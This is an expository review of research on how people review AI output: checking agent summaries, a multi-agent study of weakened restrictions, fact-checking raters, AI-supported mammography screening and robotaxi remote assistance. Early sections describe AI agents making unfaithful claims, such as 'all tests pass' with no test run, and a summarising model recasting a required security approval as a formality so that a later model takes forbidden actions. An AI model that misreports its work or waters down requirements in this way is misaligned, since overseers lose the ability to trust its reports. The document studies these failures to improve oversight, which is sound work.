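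Software can check a summary before a person reads it, but how accurately it does so varies a lot. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a model judge whether the log supported each claim. On 99 sampled claims, the model found support for 67%, while a person reading the same logs found it for 36%, so they discarded the measure. Yang and colleagues did better with a model-based checker built around the types of false claim they had catalogued. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same model caught 60% when given only a one-line request to look for unfaithful claims.

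Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich propose a simpler aid, in which the screen would link each claim about an outcome to the action that verified it and mark claims that have no such action. "All tests pass" would carry a warning if the log contained no test run. This would not have helped with the healthy production server, where a check existed but concerned the wrong version, so the link also has to show what the check examined. Claude Code's classifier works without the agent's prose, but a person needs some to navigate the log. A designer can keep the summary for that purpose and take the facts for the decision from the log itself.

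### When a requirement turns into a remark

A summary can mention a restriction but make it sound optional. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies this in chains of AI agents. In a typical task, one model correctly finds that a document must not go to an outside party until the security team approves it, and a second model writes a note for a third. In one example, the note mentions the missing approval but calls it a formality that should not hold up the deadline. The third model, which sees the note but not the full policy, acknowledges that approval is missing and asks to send the document.

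Across 1,296 runs, the restriction remained intact every time the first model's finding was passed on unchanged. When the note left the approval to someone later in the process, the restriction lost its force in 76.7% of runs, and the third model chose a forbidden action in 60.8%. Repeated summarising weakened the restriction in 97.2% of runs and led to a forbidden action in 31.9%.

Sun and colleagues then repaired 64 notes, most of them damaged in this way. Without repair, the third model chose a forbidden action in 85.2% of runs. The rate fell to zero when they restored four items: a label saying that the action must stop, what is missing, who can supply it, and what to do meanwhile. It stayed at zero when they left out any one of the last three items, but was 7.0% when they left out the stop label. In a related comparison, adding only the missing condition left the rate at 73.4%, while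 adding only the stop label brought it to zero. This supports giving review requests a separate field that states whether something blocks the action, with software copying it from the rule rather than the agent rephrasing it.

No people took part in these experiments, so they are better evidence about the notes than about the readers. A human reviewer who received the same note would start from the same weakened wording, but the rates of forbidden action don't carry over. The third model was instructed to treat the note as authoritative and to let mere caveats pass, whereas a security officer who knows the policy might stop at the words "approval missing" and call to check. A new employee who has a queue to clear and can see only the note, not the policy, is in a position much closer to the model's.

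## Fact-checking raters: evidence against ready-made verdicts

A reviewer who receives only a conclusion has to accept it or redo the work. Many review screens therefore add a reason and a confidence score to the software's recommendation, on the assumption that more context leads to better decisions. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption at Google DeepMind by asking people to judge whether sentences written by an AI were true, with different amounts of help from a second AI.

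### The sentences and the raters

The 1,918 sentences came from answers that Google's Gemini chatbot gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. One, from an answer about why some lakes are green, says that certain nutrients fertilise algae. Raters saw the whole answer, could search the web, and chose a label such as "accurate", "inaccurate", "unsupported" or "disputed". The analysis treated every label except "accurate" as "inaccurate", and counted "can't confidently assess" as a wrong answer.

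Three people specially trained in fact-checking labelled each sentence, and the majority label was treated as correct. The researchers checked some of these labels and found them very accurate. A few of the hardest sentences may still be mislabelled, and a rater who judged one of those correctly would have been marked wrong.

The raters came from Prolific, a website where people do tasks for pay. Jain and colleagues screened them for general competence but not for skill at fact-checking. In the first wave, 475 people worked without help, and each sentence received 5.5 ratings on average.

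The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the team had trained on examples written by people. It splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations, explains what they imply for each claim, and gives a verdict. The team ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded outputs with formatting errors (which left about 33), and took the majority verdict. The confidence score was the share of runs that agreed with the majority. If 20 of 33 runs gave the verdict "accurate", the confidence was 0.61.

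### Routing by confidence

The AI rater was right on 87.7% of the sentences. A single human rater was right on 75.1%, and the majority vote of the human raters on 80.6%. (An appendix gives 84.7% for the majority vote, which is also below the AI.)

Combining the AI's verdicts with human votes was more accurate than using either alone. When the AI's confidence was above 0.62, the system used its verdict, and otherwise it used the human majority vote. This sent 280 sentences to people. The AI was right on about 169 of these (60.5%) and the people on about 200 (71.3%). The 31 extra correct answers raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

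That gain required about 1,540 human ratings. At the first wave's pace of 25 ratings an hour, each extra correct answer took about two hours of work, and probably more, since doubtful sentences are slower to check. Under the cost rule for sending a case to review, this is worthwhile only if avoiding a wrong verdict is worth more than those two hours of work.

An invented batch of 1,000 statements shows how the threshold works:

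| AI's confidence | Statements | AI right | People right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or more | 700 | 665 | 574 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 200 | 160 | 156 |
| Below 0.7 | 100 | 55 | 70 |
| Total | 1,000 | 880 | 800 |

With a threshold of 0.7, people decide only the cases in the bottom row, and people and the AI together get 665 + 160 + 70 = 895 right. With a threshold of 0.9, people also decide the middle row, where the AI is slightly better, and the total falls to 891. The best threshold is the point where people stop being more accurate than the AI.

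Now suppose the AI is right just as often overall, but its confidence is unrelated to whether it is right. The 100 statements with the lowest scores are then an ordinary sample, of which the AI gets 88 right and people get 80. Handing them to people lowers the total correct from 880 to 872, and the company also pays for the reviews. Handing over a fixed share of the least certain cases doesn't help, because that still relies on the AI being wrong more often when its confidence is lower.

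Jain and colleagues' scores matched the AI's real accuracy fairly well. They picked the threshold of 0.62 because it gave one of the best results on the same 1,918 sentences, so the 89.3% figure is probably a little high. Other thresholds below 0.74 also gave better results than the AI alone, so the gain doesn't depend on using exactly 0.62.

The method helped much less in a follow-up with the same lead researcher. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, used questions from existing tests of knowledge, long-document reading and detecting deception. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 68.9% correctly, the majority vote of paid raters 49.9%, and the combination 69.3%. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so perfect routing would have reached about 78%. The router achieved almost none of this possible gain because the model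 was about as confident when wrong as when right. On the deception questions, its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The study was also too small to distinguish a gain of 0.4 points from zero.

A company can avoid relying on a model's own score by first having experts grade a sample of the model's answers. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) uses such grades to decide which AI answers to release and which to pass to experts, while controlling the error rate among the released answers. It also derives a lower limit on the human effort required.

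### What help the raters saw

In the second wave, ten separate groups of about 72 people rated the sentences on which the AI was least confident. One group had no help. The others saw different parts of the AI rater's output:

- *search results*, with the queries and short extracts from web pages
- *evidence*, the quotations the AI had selected, which a program had checked word for word against the search results
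- *reasoning*, the AI's list of claims and its explanation of each
- *verdicts*, on each claim and on the whole sentence
- *confidence*, as a word and a percentage, such as "low (65%)"

One group saw a "debate", two full AI outputs arguing for opposite verdicts. The table shows how often individual raters were right on the 280 sentences that the threshold sends to people. Figures marked "about" are estimates from the published totals and regression results.

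| What raters saw | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong | All 280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results | about 71% | about 65% | 68.7% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Verdict and confidence | about 78% | about 53% | about 68% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 84% | about 47% | about 69% |
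| Debate | about 69% | about 58% | 64.9% |

The three remaining groups saw either the verdict alone or the reasoning without verdicts. They did better than unaided raters when the AI was right and slightly worse when it was wrong, though the losses could be due to chance.

Only search results with evidence gave a clear overall improvement, and two problems weaken that result. The p-value against unaided raters is 0.023, but the study tested nine forms of help, and the chance that at least one would produce a p-value that low by luck is close to one in five. The paper also gives two figures for unaided raters, 67.3% and 69.3%. The first is probably correct because it fits the split between right and wrong verdicts, but if the second is correct, the gain is four points instead of six.

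The evidence that the full package misled people is much stronger. When its verdict was wrong, the package lowered their accuracy (p < 0.001), with or without the confidence score.

### Why the full package misled people

The full package without confidence moved raters toward the AI's verdict whether the verdict was right or wrong. Raters gained the equivalent of 25 correct answers on the 169 sentences where the AI was right and lost 18 on the 111 where it was wrong, a net gain of 7. With the evidence alone, they gained about 14 on the first group and 3 on the second, a net gain of about 17.

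The quotations were probably useful even when the verdict was wrong, because the AI can find the right page and draw the wrong conclusion from it. Raters who see only the quotations have to draw their own conclusion, but they can simply agree if they also see a verdict with a fluent explanation. A wrong explanation looks the same as a correct one.

Warnings did not prevent this. Both the tutorial and the screen told raters that the AI made mistakes. The AI's confidence was at most 62% for all 280 sentences, so the groups that saw the score knew that the verdict was doubtful, but they still followed it. Raters also took longer with every form of help than without any.

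Routing made the problem worse. If the AI were right on 88% of the cases, as it was on the full set, and people reacted in the same way, the full package would raise accuracy by about 11 points and the evidence alone by about seven. A company that tested its review screen on ordinary cases would conclude that the recommendation helps, then use the screen for a queue of only the cases where the AI is least reliable. Reviewers who always followed the verdict there would score 60.5%, the same as the AI alone.

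This evidence is a reason to test each review screen design on escalated cases and, when the AI has low confidence, to show its findings without its conclusion. Many requests must include the proposed action because the reviewer has to approve or reject it, but the screen can still leave out the AI's argument for it.

### Other experiments on explanations

Evidence from other tasks also weighs against ready-made verdicts. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, most of them on decisions. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23. Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference.

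The result did depend on whether people or the AI were better at the task alone. When people were more accurate than the AI, the combination usually beat both. In one experiment on telling bird species apart, the AI got 73% right, people 81% and the two together 90%. When the same researchers used fake hotel reviews, the AI got 73% right, people 55% and the two together 69%. People who are worse than the AI at a task also seem to be worse at noticing when it is wrong. Routing by confidence works because it picks out the cases where people are better, even in a task where the AI is better overall.

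Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers. The averages were similar, with a gain of 0.53 over people alone and a loss of 0.35 against whichever did better alone, people or AI. This time, explanations were associated with a larger gain over people alone. That is compatible with overreliance, since someone who follows a stronger AI without checking it also outperforms an unaided person. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the finer comparisons are best treated as hypotheses.

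Explanations can help if they make a wrong answer easy to spot. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues asked people which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. For some participants, the screen highlighted the AI's path through the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

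The highlighted path made no difference to overreliance in small mazes, because people could easily solve them unaided. It reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 grids, because following a line takes far less effort than finding the way out. The same path written out in words ("left, up, right") was no better than no explanation. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, overreliance fell to zero, although only 15 people saw that version.

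Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. A written argument about a factual claim takes about as much effort to check as the claim itself, so raters often skip the check. A line drawn through a maze wall is easier to check because the error is visible on the screen. Software can sometimes make errors in real decisions similarly visible, for example by showing the order total beside a refund request that exceeds it.

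Showing more of the AI's steps isn't enough. In *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025), 233 people checked facts with the AI's intermediate steps on screen. They averaged 66%, while the AI alone scored 70%.

### Asking a person about part of a case

Confidence routing hands over a whole case, but a reviewer may be needed for only one part of it. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, give a rule for choosing the parts. An AI scores every factor of a case, a person judges a few of them, and a statistical model combines the two to predict the final decision. In the simplest version of the rule, the value of asking a person about factor j is

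value(j) = β² × V

V is the variance left in people's judgments of the factor after using the AI's scores to predict them. β is how strongly that remaining part affects the outcome. The system asks about the factors with the highest values.

Suppose reviewers score a scientific paper from 1 to 10, and each factor from 0 to 1. For novelty, β is 3 and V is 0.04, so the value is 0.36. For clarity, β is also 3, but V is only 0.005 because the AI predicts people's judgments well, so the value is 0.045. For related work, V is 0.04 but β is 1, so the value is 0.04. Novelty has the highest value, so the system should ask the reviewer about it. It doesn't matter if the AI's clarity scores are always 0.2 too high, because the model can subtract a constant error.

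Tan and colleagues tested the rule on 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2019 and 2021. They divided a review into ten factors and tried three language models. When they asked GPT-5-mini directly for a decision, it recommended accepting 2,166 of the 2,246 papers that the conference had rejected. A statistical model based on GPT-5-mini's factor scores missed the reviewers' average score by about 0.70 points. Adding human judgments on three factors cut the error to 0.475, about the same as the 0.481 from human judgments on all ten factors without the AI. Asking people to judge the factors where they were likely to disagree most with the AI worked much worse.

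The rule chose the same three factors every time: the support for the paper's claims, originality and significance. A fixed list of those three would have done equally well, so the test shows that the rule can find a good list but not that it can adapt to each case. Fewer than 4% of reviews mention ethics, so its variance is tiny and the rule never chose it. Tan and colleagues recommend that people always judge such factors, even if the rule leaves them out. A shop could likewise always have a person judge a customer's allegation of identity theft.

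The study used a language model to extract human judgments from old reviews rather than asking reviewers questions, and its target was the scores in those same reviews. When the researchers took the judgments from one reviewer and the target from the others, three factors still recovered 89 to 95% of the possible improvement, compared with 94 to 98% when both came from the same reviews. It is unknown how people would judge three isolated factors while seeing the AI's scores. Tan and colleagues recommend collecting the human judgment before showing the AI's rationale.

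### From paid raters to professionals

Professionals have more practice than Prolific raters, and Jain and colleagues' results changed when their raters had more fact-checking experience. In this third wave, unaided raters were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1%. On the 280 doubtful sentences, they were right 74.1% of the time. The evidence no longer helped them, and the full package with confidence lowered their accuracy to 70.0%.

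This also weakens the study's best result. Routing combined with evidence reached 91.3%, two percentage points above routing with unaided raters, but the raters who saw the evidence took part later and some had practised. In the third wave, when the two conditions ran at the same time, the figures were 90.5% and 90.3%.

Professionals also have more at stake. Jain and colleagues offered some raters a bonus, equal to an hour's pay, for getting at least 80% right. Among unaided raters, those offered the bonus did better on the sentences the AI got wrong (67.1%, compared with 61.4%), but the full package still misled raters who were offered the bonus. In the maze experiments, paying 50 cents instead of one cent for each correct answer did reduce overreliance. Higher pay probably helps more when a careful person can see the AI's mistake.

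Pooled studies give mixed results on whether the type of participant matters. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found no significant difference between types of participant in 2024, but in 2026 they found that online crowd workers gain less from AI than other people. Xu and colleagues tested only lay raters and expect that results might differ for experts on questions that need specialist knowledge.

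The harm from a wrong verdict is the finding most likely to carry over to professional reviewers, since it persisted in practised raters and also appeared among the experienced radiologists in Dratsch's experiment. The benefit of showing evidence alone is less certain, because a professional may already know where to look. A company can test this by hiding the verdict in a random half of its escalated cases and later checking the decisions against the truth. Detecting a drop as large as the one from the full package would take about 140 decisions per screen on cases where the verdict was wrong. Detecting a six-point gain like the one from the evidence would take about 900 decisions per screen.

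## Breast-cancer screening: a risk score that sets how many radiologists read

In one group of a large two-group Swedish trial, radiologists reading screening mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) saw an AI's risk score on almost every case. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, and the score determined whether a second one did too.

### Two readers for every mammogram

European guidelines recommend *double reading*, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. Screening finds about five cancers per 1,000 women in southern Sweden, so a reader who has cleared hundreds of normal images can easily miss an abnormal one. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. At that rate, finding one extra cancer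 takes about 2,300 additional readings, and many countries are short of breast radiologists.

Each reader either clears the woman or recalls her for further tests. In difficult cases, two radiologists look at the images again in a consensus meeting and decide together. In Germany the two readings are independent, but in Skåne, the Swedish region where the trial took place, the second reader sees the first one's assessment and could rely on it too much. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice lowered doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert.

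Some cancers are missed by both readers, and others become visible only after the screening. An *interval cancer* is one diagnosed between two screening rounds, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Interval cancers generally have a worse outlook than those found at screening. When researchers re-examined the earlier mammograms, about 20 to 30% of interval cancers already showed highly suspicious signs. Counting interval cancers is therefore a good check on what readers miss, but it takes two years.

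### The route of one mammogram

The trial, called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), enrolled women at four sites between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, a mammogram took this route:

1. A radiographer takes two images of each breast. They go to the image archive, the hospital system that stores scans and lists them for radiologists. The archive assigns the examination at random to AI-supported reading or to ordinary double reading, and neither the woman nor the radiographer can see which.
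2. Transpara, a commercial program from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, gives the examination a risk score from 1 to 10.
3. The archive puts examinations with scores of 1 to 9 on a worklist for single reading and those with a score of 10 on a worklist for double reading. It flags roughly the riskiest 1% as "10H".
4. A radiologist opens the examination, with the score visible in the worklist and on the image monitor, and reads the images without any marks. If the score is 8 or more, the radiologist then reads them again with marks on the suspicious areas.
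5. If the score is 10, another radiologist also reads the examination and can see the first one's assessment.
6. The readers clear the woman, recall her, refer the case to a consensus meeting, or ask for new images if the quality is poor. Their instructions are to recall women flagged 10H unless the finding is an obvious false alarm.

The software never clears or recalls anyone. A radiologist can recall a woman with a low score, for instance if she has reported a lump and the mammogram can't safely be called normal. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience in breast imaging could use the single-reading worklist, so one of the 16 could not. Before each session, a radiologist rolled a die to decide which group's mammograms to read.

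Lång and colleagues reported an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women. It shows where the cancers were in the AI group:

| Risk score | Women | Readers | Marks shown | Recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 30,464 | One | No | 259 | 6 |
| 8 and 9 | 6,351 | One | Yes | 181 | 30 |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two | Yes | 416 | 208 |
| No score | 306 | Two | No | 5 | 0 |

Half of the women recalled with a score of 10 had cancer, compared with about one in 43 of those recalled with scores of 1 to 7. The 490 examinations flagged 10H accounted for 136 cancers, more than half of all the cancers the group's readers found.

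If two radiologists had also read the mammograms of women with scores of 8 and 9, the extra 6,351 readings would have reduced the workload saving from 44% to 37%. Readers found cancer in these women about as often as in an ordinary screening population (4.7 per 1,000), so a second reader might have found another 0.44 per 1,000, or about three cancers. By the same reasoning, a second reading for everyone with a score of 1 to 7 would have found less than one additional cancer. Both estimates are rough and may be too high, because the AI's score and marks may already provide part of the benefit of a second reader.

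### What the trial found

The trial's primary outcome was the rate of interval cancers. The trial tested whether the AI procedure was *non-inferior*, meaning that it led to at most 20% more interval cancers than double reading. The designers accepted this margin because the procedure would save a great deal of reading. At the control group's rate, a 20% increase is about one additional interval cancer per 2,800 women.

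Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported the result in 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, after excluding 19 of the 105,934 women. The table combines their figures with the interim ones and with the full trial's detection rates, as given in *Augmentation or erosion?*. Brackets hold 95% confidence intervals.

| Measure | Women counted | AI-supported reading | Double reading without AI |
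|---|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | All | 1.55 (1.23–1.92) | 1.76 (1.42–2.15) |
| Cancers found at screening per 1,000 | All | 6.4 (5.7–7.1) | 5.0 (4.4–5.6) |
| Sensitivity | All | 80.5% (76.4–84.2) | 73.8% (68.9–78.3) |
| Specificity | All | 98.5% (98.4–98.6) | 98.5% (98.4–98.6) |
| Recalled | First 80,033 | 2.2% (2.0–2.3) | 2.0% (1.9–2.2) |
| False positives | First 80,033 | 1.5% (1.4–1.7) | 1.5% (1.4–1.7) |
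| Screen readings | First 80,033 | 46,345 | 83,231 |
| Consensus meetings | First 80,033 | 1,584 | 1,576 |

The AI group had 0.88 times as many interval cancers as the control group (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper end is just inside the 20% margin, so the AI procedure met the trial's non-inferiority criterion. The trial didn't show that AI reduces interval cancers, because the data are consistent with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more.

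The 29% gain in cancers found at screening (confidence interval 9 to 51%) is more certain, but its value is harder to judge. Per 1,000 women, the AI group had 1.4 more cancers found at screening and only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Ordinary screening would probably have found some of the other 1.2 in the next round, and others may be *overdiagnosed*, meaning they would never have caused trouble.

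Sensitivity doesn't settle this question. It is the share of all known cancers that screening found, so an overdiagnosed cancer raises it as much as a dangerous one. In the interim analysis, readers in the AI group found 60 *in situ* cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue, compared with 38 in the control group. Somewhat reassuringly, Gommers and colleagues found that in the full trial sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for in situ ones. None of the trial's published analyses had deaths or overdiagnosis as an outcome.

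The AI group's workload consisted of 36,815 single readings, 5,750 readings of women with a score of 10, 612 readings of women without a score, and 3,168 readings in consensus meetings. At 50 examinations an hour, the reduction from the control group would save one radiologist about 4.6 months of work. But Lång and colleagues did not measure time, and the readings avoided were mostly second looks at low-risk images, which are probably quicker than average. The percentage of hours saved is therefore likely to be lower than the 44% reduction in readings.

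### Why the readers see the score

Paid raters followed an AI's verdict on factual claims even when it was wrong, which seems a reason to hide the risk score from radiologists too. Other screening studies hide it. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, radiologists in the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD could not see the AI's results, and any examination above a set risk score went to the consensus conference even if neither radiologist had flagged it.

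MASAI's designers wanted the score to influence readers. They expected readers to recall fewer healthy women when they knew a woman's risk was low, and to look harder and miss fewer cancers when they knew it was high.

The AI's score can change what a reader should conclude from the same finding. If a faint shadow were ten times as common in breasts with cancer as in breasts without it, seeing one would raise the chance of cancer to about 44% for a woman with a score of 10, because readers found 72 cancers per 1,000 women in that group. For a woman with a score of 1 to 7, where the rate was 0.2 per 1,000, it would raise the chance to only 0.2%. A good reader would recall the first woman and probably clear the second. The calculation overstates the gap, though, because the AI has analysed the same images and its score may already reflect the shadow.

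MASAI also differs from the fact-checking experiment. Jain and colleagues' raters saw only the cases the AI was least sure about, whereas MASAI's radiologists read every case, and the risk score is usually a good guide. The score also comes without an argument, and a radiologist can inspect a marked area of an image in seconds.

With a low score, the reader has no such place to inspect, and overreliance could do the most harm here. If the software misses a woman's cancer, only one reader examines her mammograms, and that reader has been told she is low-risk. Lång and colleagues concluded in 2023 that the score and marks had not caused a harmful bias, because false positives had not increased. But false positives show only whether the software leads readers to recall too many women. If it led them to clear too many, interval cancers would increase, and evidence on those came only with the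 final analysis.

The readers also overrode high scores. They were told to recall women flagged 10H, but recalled only 189 of the 490, and 136 of those had cancer. The interim analysis came too early to show whether any of the other 301 had a cancer that the readers wrongly dismissed. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a 2024 statement by five radiology societies, warns of this opposite error, which it calls algorithmic aversion.

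### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

The experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described earlier, is the best-known evidence that radiologists follow wrong advice. It predates the MASAI results on interval cancers, and its simulated AI gave a finished rating of each mammogram, not a risk score.

*Automation bias in action* used a real product, Lunit, and tested the more worrying case of cancers that the software misses. Ten readers from the British national screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 examinations without AI, then again with it six weeks later. On the 14 examinations where the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. Everyone read without AI first, so the study can't separate the effect of the AI from the effect of reading the cases a second time, but a drop that large is hard to explain by reading order alone.

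AI output could also prevent errors in that study. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one examination in which six of the ten readers marked a harmless area without AI, but only two did with it.

*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, a reader study with a more ordinary mix of right and wrong advice, found that radiologists were more accurate overall with AI. They read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. According to the Radiological Society of North America's *AI spots more lesions on mammograms*, the 12 radiologists also spent more time looking at the real lesions, with no evidence of a change in total reading time.

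MASAI's figures allow a rough estimate of how much the British result would matter in routine screening. Readers in the AI group found six cancers among women with scores of 1 to 7. If those were only 39% of the visible cancers, there were about 15, and unaided readers with a sensitivity of 71% would have found 11. The loss would be about five cancers, while screening found 41 more cancers in the whole AI group than in the control group. The estimate is rough because the two studies used different software and the British cases were not a sample of ordinary screening. But it shows how AI can make readers much worse at finding the cancers it misses and still increase the total number found.

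Screening programmes had poor results with earlier detection software that, like current AI, marked suspicious areas on images. After one introduction of this software, detection of in situ cancers rose from 1.17 to 1.57 per 1,000 mammograms (p = 0.09), with no similar rise in invasive cancers. The software also increased false positives and costs. Partly for these reasons, MASAI's readers got no marks on examinations with scores below 8. On the rest, Transpara marked only areas with a regional score above 42 on a scale that ends at 98.

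### Thresholds, updates and images without a score

The trial needed little new equipment on the radiologists' side because the scores and separate worklists appeared in the archive they already used. However, when a woman came back for new images because the first ones were poor, the archive treated them as a new examination and randomly assigned them to a group again. As a result, 24 women in the AI group had their repeat images read in the ordinary way, and 26 in the control group had theirs read with AI. These numbers were too small to matter to the trial, but a routine service could lose a case's history in the same way.

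Transpara's makers calibrated the score so that about a tenth of examinations would fall on each level. In Skåne, 7.2% scored 10 and 21.0% scored 1. A hospital that fixes its threshold at 10 therefore doesn't know in advance how many second readings it will need. For the 10H flag, the trial's researchers instead chose a cut-off of 9.8 after looking at how scores were distributed in the local population. This kept the flagged group at 1.2%, close to the intended 1%.

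A software update can shift the distribution of scores again. If the share of examinations with a score of 10 fell from 7.2% to 5%, about 880 women in every 40,000 would lose their second reader, and no radiologist would notice from the cases on the screen. Such problems can stay hidden for a long time. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a model used in hundreds of American hospitals to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Doctors saw its alerts one patient at a time, and when researchers finally checked it on 38,455 hospital stays, they found it had missed two-thirds of the cases.

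Lång and colleagues plan to keep the trial's mammograms so that researchers can run new versions of the software on them and compare the scores with the known outcomes. A programme could do this before it installs an update, and reset its threshold so that the double-reading list contains as many of the known cancers as before. Lång and colleagues also say that any service using AI needs a system to monitor the software's performance.

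The trial had two safeguards of this kind. Staff watched whether the recall rate fell below the 2.1% seen in the six months before the trial, since a drop could mean that readers were missing cancers. The trial could also have been halted if the AI group's detection rate had been as low as 3 per 1,000. Recalls give an early warning, but they are noisy: a clinic that screens 1,000 women in a week would expect 21 recalls, and chance alone could easily make that 12 or 30. The distribution of scores is available the same day, so it is the better first check after an update, although it can't show whether the scores are right.

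The software failed to produce a score in 306 cases (0.8%). Those examinations went to ordinary double reading, which is the safe default here because it gives the woman more human attention. This default requires enough radiologists to do the extra reading. If the software failed for a day, every examination would need double reading, and a service that had cut its staff by the full amount of work the software saves would soon have a backlog.

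### Outside the trial

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of AI in Germany's national screening programme that covered 463,094 women. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, readers found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, while recalls were about the same (37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000). The women were not randomly assigned, so differences between the groups may explain part of the gain. German screening also requires two radiologists to read each mammogram, so PRAIM is evidence for using AI as an aid but not for dropping a reader.

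Denmark's Capital Region reduced its readings by about a third. The University of Copenhagen's *AI successfully helps detecting more breast cancers around Danish capital* compares women screened before and after the change. Detection rose from 0.70% to 0.82%, and false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. False positives did not fall in MASAI, but Skåne's readers already had a rate of 1.5%, so there was less room for improvement.

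The first reservation about using a single reader is that the results of one trial may not generalise. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre in 2023 said that others would have to repeat the experiment many times before anyone could draw general conclusions. Two other prospective studies have since reported results, but in ScreenTrustCAD the AI replaced one of the two radiologists, and a Korean study took place in a programme that already used single reading. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pools the three studies but advises against using the pooled result because the studies addressed different questions.

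MASAI's 16 radiologists all worked at one unit, and most were experienced, with 12 reading at least 5,000 mammograms a year. Less experienced readers tend to recall more healthy women, and Lång and colleagues expect that the requirements for single readers will need revision. They had worried that radiologists reading alone would be anxious and send more cases to consensus meetings, but the number hardly changed.

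They are more concerned about the long term. Once radiologists believe the AI is safe, they may rely on it more, and a trial in which everyone knew researchers were watching may not show this. A colonoscopy study hints at the problem. At four Polish centres, doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations done without AI before AI came into routine use, and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two three-month periods and had no control group, so something else may have caused the fall. If radiologists lose skill in the same way, the fallback for images without a score becomes weaker too.

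Other researchers would go further and remove the reader from low-risk cases. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a retrospective Norwegian study of 30,724 examinations in which radiologists would read only the ones the AI ranked as high-risk. That would cut reading by about 70% and miss 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. MASAI's figures are similar. If the software had cleared everyone with a score of 1 to 7, it would have missed six of the 244 cancers (2.5%) and removed about two-thirds of the remaining readings. Keeping one reader for these women takes about 100 hours of work per cancer found, and also lets a doctor act on a lump the woman has reported.

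In Britain, a trial that began recruiting in November 2026 will test single reading on a much larger scale. Nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites will take part over three years, and a specialist will still see every scan, according to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*. The Royal College of Radiologists welcomed the trial in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* but warned that it would not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

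## Robotaxis: a vehicle that asks a person for help

A robotaxi that needs a person's judgement may be stopped in a traffic lane with cars behind it, so its review request has to reach someone within seconds, whereas a mammogram can wait until the next morning for a second reader.

In February 2026, Waymo had about 3,000 robotaxis in six American cities, which provided more than 400,000 paid trips a week with nobody at the wheel. When the driving software needs help, it contacts a *remote assistant*, who is the reviewer. A remote assistant gives information or advice to a vehicle that drives itself, whereas a remote driver steers and brakes it.

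Much of the public information about this work comes from an inquiry by Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts, who wrote to seven companies in February 2026. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) contains the reply from Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, and the same published file includes Waymo's ten-page letter of 17 February. The companies were writing to a critic and had good reason to present themselves well. Two failures, one involving a wrong answer about a school bus and the other a power cut in San Francisco, give a less flattering view of Waymo's system.

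### From question to answer

According to Waymo's letter, the software sends a request when it meets an ambiguous situation in which more context might help, even if it could proceed confidently. Assistants do not watch the vehicles for signs of trouble, and the software sends no request if it misreads a scene without detecting any ambiguity.

The request goes to an available assistant who has passed a test for that type of question. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes a screen that shows live video from the vehicle's exterior cameras beside a three-dimensional picture of what the software has detected. The assistant can rewind both views, and comparing them can reveal an object that the software has misread.

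The request is usually a question. If traffic cones stand in an unusual pattern at a construction site, the question might be which lane they are meant to close. The assistant can reply with a fact, such as "the left lane is closed", ask the vehicle to use a particular lane, or, in the hardest cases, propose a path for it to follow. Other requests are much simpler, such as checking whether the vehicle is empty or clean.

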